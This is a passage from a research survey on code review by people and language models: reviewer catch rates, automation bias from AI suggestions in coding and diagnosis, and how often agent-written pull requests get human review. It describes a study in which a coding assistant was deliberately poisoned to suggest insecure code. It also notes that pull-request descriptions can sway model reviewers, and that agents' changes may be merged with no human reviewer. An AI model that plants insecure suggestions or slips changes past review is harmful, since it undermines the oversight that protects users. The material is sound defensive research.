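About 65% of the reviewers found the SQL injection, but only 21% found the missing check for negative numbers, though both flaws come from trusting user input. Those who found the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. They seem to have recognised a familiar pattern, which does not help people find a fault with no familiar form, such as a date that is wrong only in Tokyo's time zone.

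The change also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it.

Reviewers can do badly even when security is the purpose of the review. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested security-focused reviews of web applications that contained SQL injections. According to Braz and colleagues, those reviews were also relatively ineffective.

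### Hints and checklists

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 20 then found it.

A later experiment compared separate groups instead of giving the same people a second chance. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. The code had two security flaws. When the database returned an error, the program logged the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak.

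One group received no hint. Another was asked to look for security problems and given a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same request and a checklist, one with 22 questions and the other with seven questions chosen to fit this change. The table combines the two checklist groups, whose results were similar, and includes the 2021 results for comparison.

| Planted fault | No hint | Hint about security | Hint and checklist |
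|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81%, after a second look | not tested |
| No check for negative numbers (2021) | 21% | 32%, after a second look | not tested |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 3% | 46% | 46% |
| Passwords protected with MD5 (2022) | 21% | 61% | 63% |

Braz and colleagues summarise the 2022 result by saying that reviewers given a hint were "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who noticed MD5 roughly tripled, and the share who noticed the logged password rose from almost none to nearly half.

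The checklists made no measurable difference, although both included questions that pointed to the two flaws. More than half of the people who worked through a checklist still missed the logged password. Some reviewers said they didn't know enough about security to recognise a flaw, and they couldn't get that knowledge from a checklist question.

The hint probably worked because many reviewers had been attending to something else. One had concentrated on structure and readability, and another had assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A project could therefore benefit a good deal from one sentence asking the reviewer of a workflow file to consider what an attacker could do with it. But the participants saw the hint only once, and people might stop reading such a sentence if it appeared on every pull request, as they do with repeated prompts.

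A hint may also draw attention away from other faults. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who looked again after the warning reported the ordinary bug they had missed the first time. The 2022 code had no other planted faults, so that experiment couldn't show whether asking for a security review had this effect.

All these rates come from people who finished an online task. They were unpaid, but $5 was donated to charity for each complete response. In 2022, 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before finishing. Those who stayed may be more diligent than most reviewers, but they were reading unfamiliar code that nobody was going to use.

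### Reviewing with a model's comments in view

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when reviewers start from a model's review. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, each available in Java and Python. They reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, not diffs.

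The researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. About 70% were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, and the rest were functional errors. The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

- **No model review:** the developer started from the code alone.
- **ChatGPT's review:** the developer started from comments written by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete them.
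- **A complete review:** the developer started from comments that identified every planted issue. The researchers wrote these, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and presented them as automatic.

| Result | No model review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
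| Issues the developer added, on average | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The third row follows from the others, because developers kept an average of 7.1 of ChatGPT's comments and all four comments in the complete review.

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review wrote longer reviews but did not find a larger share of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other comments averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that starting from ChatGPT's review led people to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. ChatGPT missed, for example, that the hexadecimal option in a number-conversion program used base 8 instead of base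 16.

"High severity" needs some caution because it refers to the planted issues as a group, and most of them made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it fail. The two raters also agreed only modestly.

Starting from the model's review didn't save developers time either. These reviews took longer on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Even when all the model's comments were correct, developers had to read them and check them against the code.

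Developers with the complete review reported nearly all the planted issues and the others reported about half, but confidence hardly varied between the conditions. A reviewer's confidence in her work is therefore a poor reason to skip a second review.

The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that the review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding one. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have been too small and call for replications.

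### Faults the model doesn't flag

ChatGPT's comments also influenced where people found problems. Together, the developers who worked without a model commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but the total was lower with ChatGPT because people who had received the same comments tended to write about the same places.

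A second human reviewer adds less when both reviewers start from the same model's comments, because they are then more likely to overlook the same lines.

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the final reviews contained 50%. This suggests that the developers found roughly one in seven of the issues ChatGPT had missed. Without a model, they found about half of all the planted issues.

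That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the comments. It mixes an average with a median, and the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people to find too. But the result is consistent with automation bias.

The complete review avoided this problem because it included every planted issue. In practice, a reviewer can't tell from a list of sensible comments whether the list is complete. For example, Copilot could comment correctly on a variable name and a missing test in the invoice fix but miss the time-zone bug.

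File order and existing comments also influence where reviewers look. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another, by Spadini and others, existing comments helped 85 reviewers find particular kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. So a comment can alert reviewers to similar faults as well as draw their attention away from different ones.

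Some tools are now designed to direct reviewers' attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes one that points reviewers to regions within a file, based on the kinds of concern that human reviewers act on. This could make good use of limited time if the tool chooses the regions well. But reviewers would pay less attention elsewhere, so they could more easily miss bugs of a kind they rarely raise, or changes made by an attacker who can influence which regions the tool chooses.

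Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's review only after the person has finished their own. Their experiment supports the reason for this order, but they didn't test whether it helps people find more faults.

It is also unclear how much the result applies to current models. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which ten people reviewed one pull request with a model's summary and concerns shown at the start, and another with a model that answered only when asked. The researchers designed the second version partly to avoid the narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues had found. Participants generally preferred the first version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. However, the trial did not record how many faults they found, and reviewers are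 least likely to notice what the model left out when a change is unfamiliar.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) listed controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written pull requests as work still to be done.

### What current models catch

GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues, and newer models are much better reviewers. Yang and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task was a real pull request that had introduced a bug. People had caught half of these bugs before the merge and found the other half only later. The model could search the repository and run code, but nobody told it that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the ten tested, judged by majority vote whether any of the first five findings matched the known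 bug.

Claude Opus 5 was the best model, with the average catch rate of 71.9% mentioned earlier. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the experiments on people. The bugs are real, but the dataset includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and by design people had caught exactly half of them before the merge. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%, by adding the bugs people caught before the merge to the bugs the model found in the other half.

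The combined figure assumes that a reviewer who has read the model's comments still finds everything she would have found alone, and Tufano's experiment gives reason to doubt this. In that figure, people find about 36% of the bugs that Opus 5 misses. If they found only one in seven, as in the rough estimate above, the total would fall to about 76%. That is still better than either people or the model alone on these bugs, so a strong model can more than make up for the bugs reviewers miss because it diverts their attention. Those extra missed bugs would be ones the model also misses, including any in changes written to deceive it.

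### The missing false-alarm rate

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. A typical review by Opus 5 contained about six findings, but the researchers checked for only one known bug. The other findings may be real bugs that nobody had recorded, minor suggestions or mistakes.

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, come closer to measuring a false-alarm rate, but for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. They had it review files from 179 pull requests that people had already commented on. It raised only 10% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised. The researchers then read 292 of its other comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful, so a developer would have had to read and dismiss the rest.

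Without such a figure for current models, a team can't tell how often a model that can block merges would stop a sound change, or whether it's worth asking for more thorough reviews. Yang and colleagues found that asking for comprehensive findings improved some models by about five percentage points at little extra cost. With Opus 5, the same request raised the number of findings someone would have to read from about six to about ten per review, but the share of bugs found in the first ten findings rose by less than two points.

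### Where model reviewers fail

Yang and colleagues also estimated which features of a change made it harder for models to catch the bug, while holding the other features constant. They report these effects as odds ratios. To put them in more familiar terms, suppose a model catches 72% of the bugs in one kind of change:

- **Bug fixes:** if the 72% applies to new features, the model would catch about 57% in otherwise similar bug fixes. The researchers suggest that models may concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks.
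- **Bugs that don't show in the diff:** if the 72% applies to bugs visible in the changed lines, the model would catch about 50% of those that require knowledge of other files, the project or the program's behaviour when it runs.
- **Large or mixed changes:** detection also fell as the diff grew, and when one pull request combined several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration.

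Models were also worse at catching bugs that make software hard to use, and better at catching severe bugs.

The invoice example falls into two of the difficult groups, because it is a bug fix and nothing in the changed lines shows that the company has customers in Tokyo. Its description would also say that the date is now correct, which can mislead a model. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition as correct because a code comment and the pull request's description both described what the code was supposed to do.

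The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in 8% of their steps. When Opus 5 ran a program, it sometimes found bugs that the other models had missed just by reading the code.

Detection fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company. The diff showed 23% of those bugs, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, but this difference explains only about a fifth of the gap. The private code can't have been in the models' training data, but some of the public projects, including later fixes, may have been.

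People did relatively better than models on problems that make code harder to maintain, and worse on severe bugs. Part of this difference may come from how Yang and colleagues collected the bugs. Users are likely to report a severe bug after a release, so it enters the data as one that reviewers missed. Users have little reason to report code that is merely hard to maintain, so these problems enter the data mostly when a reviewer has caught them.

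Yang and colleagues conclude that projects can leave only narrow, low-consequence changes to models without a person involved. They also suggest a cheaper model setup may be enough for small, uniform changes. Results from Airbnb show that it can be dangerous to assume a small diff is safe. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) gave three models 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability into the company's software. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. GPT-5.5 also judged all the findings, which may have helped its own score. This test, too, left out false alarms.

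In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 reported no problems and opened no files. These were mostly small diffs, such as a one-line parameter change, a new dependency or an edit to a configuration file. The models had instructions to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which may have encouraged this. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri instead asked Opus 4.7 to audit existing code, it explored much further and found 37% of 49 vulnerabilities.

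Looking at the right code wasn't always enough to recognise the fault. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 examined the same lines, which let a request bypass an authorisation check. Sonnet described them as an unusual way to write the code, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use them to carry out a privileged operation for any user. To rule out a flaw like that, a reviewer has to know who should be allowed to do what, which is rarely clear from a one-line diff.

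## Experiments on people given wrong or manipulated advice

A reader can still find a bug that a model fails to mention, but wrong advice is harder to deal with because she has to reject something that looks like help. Several groups of researchers have tested whether people reject it, some by planting errors in a model's output and others by recording how people responded to errors the model made itself.

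### A poisoned programming assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied poisoning, in which an attacker adds insecure examples to a model's training data so that the model later suggests insecure code.

They first surveyed 238 people, about 90% of them students, although most had been paid to program. Nearly all (95%) had used AI tools for coding. About half said they always or often trusted tools that complete a line as the programmer types it, but only 12% said this of tools that write whole pieces of code from a description in English. Respondents rarely had security in mind, and only three gave it as a reason for distrust. Of those who answered a later email, 92% had never heard of poisoning.

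Oh and colleagues then brought 30 professional developers into a laboratory. They averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 worked in cybersecurity. Each developer wrote three short functions: one to encrypt social security numbers, one to look up students in a database, and one to find a website's internet address. Ten developers had a tool that generated code from a description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had neither. The researchers had poisoned both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks, but didn't tell the developers.

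The table shows the share of developers whose code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who took the flaw from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

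Across the four flaws, developers using the generation tool accepted the insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for those using the completion tool. Survey respondents had said they trusted generation tools less, so stated distrust may be a poor guide to what people reject, although the respondents and the developers were different people.

Developers who accept a bad suggestion may have written the same flaw without it. In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the flaw, so the poisoned suggestion made no difference to the final share of developers with flawed code. The harm is clearest for the encryption method and the system command, where far more developers wrote insecure code with the generation tool than without a tool.

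The poisoned tool did harm partly by replacing safer sources. The developers without a tool did better, but not because they were more alert. Four of them had used the same web page, whose encryption example happened to be secure. In the system-command task, eight wrote safe code because they never considered a risky option that is off by default.

Expertise gave little protection. Most of the security specialists already knew about the dangers in these tasks but concentrated on getting the code to work. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding." He had first chosen a secure encryption method, but accepted the weak method while using the completion tool to fix an unrelated error. With only four specialists in each group, the experiment couldn't detect a modest benefit from expertise.

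The developers were also writing small programs in limited time for a study that paid $12. A reviewer who reads a finished pull request doesn't have to get the code working, so she may have more attention for security, but she hasn't worked on the problem herself.

### Assistants that were unreliable but not manipulated

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested an assistant that had not been tampered with. It ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model, not the company's current coding agent of the same name. Of the 47 participants, most of them students, 33 had the assistant and 14 didn't. Everyone could search the web.

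In four of the five tasks, the share of secure answers was 14 to 22 percentage points lower with the assistant. For example, 36% of participants with the assistant wrote a database query open to attack, compared with 7% of those without it. Results were mixed on the fifth task, which was in C.

Perry and colleagues found that, after adjusting for participants' experience, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all the tasks. This estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so their evidence is weaker than they suggest when they describe the code written with the assistant as significantly less secure.

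People with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did in every task. Among them, those who wrote insecure code tended to trust the assistant more. In a task about restricting access to files, their average trust was 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 among those whose code was secure. Only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap could also exist because people who knew enough to solve the task had reason to doubt the assistant, rather than because their doubt made the code secure.

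A third experiment found little or no harm to security. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant based on another early OpenAI model. The assisted group had, if anything, fewer severe security bugs per line of code, and the researchers concluded that its rate was at most 10% higher than the other group's.

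The researchers chose that 10% as the largest increase they would tolerate, then tested whether the data ruled out anything worse. But *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites it as if the assistant had caused 10% more bugs. The choice of measure also matters, because the assisted students wrote longer programs, which lowers the number of bugs per line. They had 2.21 severe bugs per function, slightly more than the others' 2.09.

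Sandoval and colleagues traced 36% of the assisted group's bugs to accepted suggestions and 63% to code the students had written themselves, which helps explain the small effect. Memory is easy to mishandle in C, and students often do, so an assistant that makes similar mistakes adds few bugs. Bad advice does the most harm to people who would otherwise have got the answer right, like the developers who found the secure web page.

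All of these experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their rates are a poor guide to how often current tools suggest insecure code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* notes that a 2023 replication found the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. The experiments are still useful as evidence of how people check code. Participants mostly checked whether it worked and seldom whether it was safe.

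### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Medical researchers have given doctors wrong advice at random in trials, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for such a trial, designed to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. The results are in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

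Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The share of cases in which the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct was 18 points lower in the group that received flawed recommendations.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

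*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations significantly lowered accuracy compared with no advice. Correct recommendations made a right decision about ten times as likely.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and others, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

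Experience helped here, unlike in Oh's laboratory experiment, but even the experts got most of those cases wrong. A run of correct suggestions may have made people less careful, and coding tools also produce such runs because most of their suggestions are sound.

Errors that arise naturally may do less damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with a model's prediction in view. The prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and the result met the researchers' strict definition of harm. This rate can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, because the tasks and definitions differ, but it is a reason not to assume that people always accept a model's errors.

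Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

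A review by Wang and others, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis. The effects vary widely, and the review found a substantial risk of publication bias, where favourable results are more likely to be published. A project that adds a human reviewer to a strong model, or a model to a strong reviewer, therefore can't assume that the pair will do as well as the better of the two, and has to check whether the pair finds more faults.

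### Honest errors and crafted ones

None of these experiments compared accidental errors with errors designed to persuade. For a single suggestion, the difference may not matter much to the developer. Oh's tool suggested an unsafe database query because the researchers had poisoned it, while Perry's assistant produced the same kind of flaw without an attacker, and a developer needed the same knowledge to reject either one.

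An attacker, though, can also supply reasons to believe the suggestion is right. A study of dermatology suggests how much such reasons could matter. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. The errors were the model's own. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong:

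- When the doctor thought that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, she kept her own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%).
- When she thought that none did, she kept it in 23 of 25 (92%).

If an attacker could make every wrong answer look well supported, doctors might keep a correct answer only about a third of the time, instead of the two thirds that Chanda and colleagues found overall. This estimate is uncertain because the study did not assign convincing sources at random. Some of the wrong answers may have been more plausible, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

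In a pull request, the description, the code comments and a report of passing tests play a similar part to the cited sources. They can be accurate and still fail to show that the change is safe. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a change is described can sway a model reviewer's judgement of its security too, and that withholding the description restored detection in the affected cases.

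Whether a fault came from error or manipulation matters more once a reviewer has found it. She can correct a mistake in the invoice code and carry on, but if someone manipulated the agent, the rest of the change and anything else the agent did in that session are also suspect. If she treats every fault as a mistake, she could remove the one she noticed and merge another.

### What changes when the advice is code

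The doctors in these trials worked on written cases and couldn't examine a patient or order a test to check the model's answer. Developers can run the program, which gives them evidence independent of the model's explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to check, so an easy test might reduce automation bias as well as catch faults.

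But running the code helped little in the programming experiments, because people tested whether it worked rather than whether it was secure. In Oh's experiment, all the code worked except one developer's encryption function, but much of it was insecure. One of Perry's participants received insecure code that also lacked a line needed to run it. He added the line, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code with the security flaw still in it. He had focused on the visible error, and once the tests passed he had a reason to stop looking.

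A test for the database flaw has to supply text written to misuse the query and check that the program handles it safely. Someone has to think of that danger once, and then the test runs on every change without relying on anyone's attention. The evidence from medicine therefore applies best to faults that no existing test covers, such as a new route around an authorisation check or a change that solves the wrong problem.

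Permission prompts are closer to the medical cases. Users usually can't test a command before approving it, and in Anthropic's experiment most people approved a plainly dangerous one.

Code reviewers also have more time than the doctors did, and a colleague may look at the same change. But a doctor in a trial knows that diagnosis is the task, while a developer may treat approval as a step toward finishing something else. It isn't clear which difference matters most, so the medical percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for code review.

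### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the model's can compare the two instead of starting from the model's. One developer in Oh's study gave this as her reason for doing the system-command task without the tool. She had started an earlier task with the tool and felt that if she did so again, she "wouldn't even consider other solutions". She was one of three people in her group of ten who avoided the flaw in the system-command task.

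The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but incomplete. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the model erred. They were more likely to be misled when they saw its output early and had little help interpreting it.

In Chanda's study, all the doctors answered before seeing the model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw it, which led them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 correct ones to wrong. But they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Because every doctor followed the same order, the study can't show how many more correct answers they would have given up if they had seen the advice first.

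*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others that did vary the order. Doctors used a model as either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with using conventional resources. Overall performance can improve even if doctors become no better at rejecting wrong advice.

For code review, this remedy requires time for a full unaided reading, which may be worthwhile for a change to a login system but not for a routine change. It is also hard to apply to permission prompts, because the user has nothing to judge until the agent proposes a command.

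### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Explanations often fail to protect people from wrong advice. A randomised study by Jabbour and others, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased model. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the model's reasoning didn't eliminate the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Chanda's results suggest this happens because a source that seems to support a wrong answer gives the reader a reason to accept it.

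An explanation may still help if it gives the reader something specific to check. A reviewer can test "this function is only called after login" by searching the code, but she would have to take "this change is secure" on trust. The medical studies didn't compare these two kinds of explanation.

Warnings about a model's reliability have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three models from different families and shown with a red, amber or green light.

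These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Deliberate errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial, so the warnings might recover about half of such a loss, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different doctors. The improvement can't be attributed to either warning alone, because the doctors saw both. The score covers all six cases, so it combines any gain from rejecting wrong advice with any loss from doubting correct advice.

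Adding a similar light to code suggestions or review comments would mean running three more models each time. The model that made a mistake wouldn't be the one rating it, as it is when an agent rates its own changes to issues. But an attacker who misled all the rating models would produce a green light, which might make the reviewer less careful than having no light.

### Planted errors that reviewers know about

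A team could also plant known faults in its own work and tell reviewers to expect some. Airport security does something similar by showing screeners artificial images of weapons among the real luggage. Planting faults regularly might counteract the trust that builds up over a long run of sound suggestions.

These experiments planted errors to measure how well people performed, not to improve their performance. The developers in Oh's study didn't know about the poisoned tools, so the results don't show whether a standing warning would have made them more careful. The closest evidence comes from Braz's study, in which code reviewers found more security flaws after a single warning to look for them.

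Even if planted faults don't make anyone more alert, they would let a team measure its own catch rate, which it can't get from studies of doctors or students. A small trial gives only a rough figure. If reviewers caught 20 of 40 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 65%. The team would also spend time writing realistic faults and reviewing them, and it would need a reliable way to keep every missed fault out of the main branch.

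## What pull-request records show about review in practice

People in experiments review code because researchers have asked them to, but a pull request in a working project may get no review at all. GitHub's public records give some idea of how often that happens.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. The requests came from AIDev, a dataset that identifies whether an agent or a person wrote each one.

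About 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that did, only AI tools reviewed 59%, only people reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. People took part in reviewing 5,350 pull requests, or 16% of the total.

### Agents and people in the same repositories

The 16% could mean that people accept agents' code without reading it, or that these projects review very little of anyone's code. To find out which, Duma and colleagues looked at the repositories where the dataset had pull requests from both agents and people. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are shares of all pull requests from each group.

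| Recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any human review** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

In these repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as other people's work. The low overall figure comes from the remaining repositories, where people took part in reviewing about 10% of the agents' pull requests and 74% had no recorded review. Some of those repositories may be one-person projects, where nobody else would review any change.

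About 70% of pull requests had no visible human review, whether an agent or a person wrote them, so the records don't show that people skip review because an agent wrote the code. The comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

A pull request with no recorded review may still have been reviewed. Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if it has no comments, even if someone approved it silently. If a maintainer tested the invoice fix for Tokyo and then clicked "approve" without writing anything, the fix would still count as unreviewed.

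The 61% covers both merged and unmerged pull requests, so it also doesn't measure the share of agents' code that reached users unread. If a maintainer glances at a poor pull request and closes it, the record shows no review, but the code never enters the project.

### Steering the agent and evaluating the change

Duma and colleagues also sorted people's comments by purpose. Steering comments give an agent an order, such as telling Copilot to fix a failing style check, and a second group gives commands to ordinary bots. The researchers treat all other comments as human review of the change.

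In the repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 26% of people's comments on the agent-written ones were steering, compared with 2% on the human-written ones. Human review, meaning comments about the change itself, made up 66% of people's comments on agents' pull requests and 94% on other people's. People took part equally often in both, but left about 0.6 review comments per reviewed pull request when an agent had written it and 1.1 when a person had.

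Steering is weak evidence that someone checked the code, since a person can tell an agent to fix the tests without reading what it wrote. But the researchers sorted comments by their wording, mainly by looking for an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" or "run", so a maintainer who found the Tokyo bug by evaluating the change and then asked Copilot to fix it would also be counted as steering. "Thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me) count as human review, even if the commenter hasn't read the code. The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the rules had sorted 96.5% correctly, but even perfect sorting wouldn't show who had read the code.

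### How the definition changes the count

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. It counts formal reviews by someone other than the author, which can include approvals without comments. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had such a review. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

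Review was much rarer for people the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, at about 50%, before the paper could detect any AI-written pull requests. It then fell below 30%. Part of that fall came from changes in which repositories were active, since the median in a fixed set of repositories was 40%.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a set of statistics on a public website, covers 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026, in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 44.3% of them, GitHub listed no human reviewer other than the author. The table breaks this down by tool, including the coding agents Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. The merge rates in the last column come from a separate count that includes unmerged requests.

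| Agent | Merged requests with a human reviewer | Median time to merge | Share of requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 66.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 80.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 61.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 87.1% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | 43.3% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 91.5% |

The sample has 230 pull requests, so the 44.3% could be off by about six points either way through chance alone. The figures for individual tools are much less certain. If the sample were split equally, each tool would have about 38 pull requests, and its percentage could be off by 15 points. The ranking may also reflect who uses each tool. For example, companies with strict merge rules may prefer one tool, while people working alone prefer another.

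A person can merge a change without submitting a formal review, so a high merge rate with little review doesn't imply that the agent merges its own work, although Amplifying interprets it that way. When an agent works through a developer's own account, the developer is the pull request's author, so her own reading of the change doesn't count as a review, however careful it was, and it isn't a check by a second person either.

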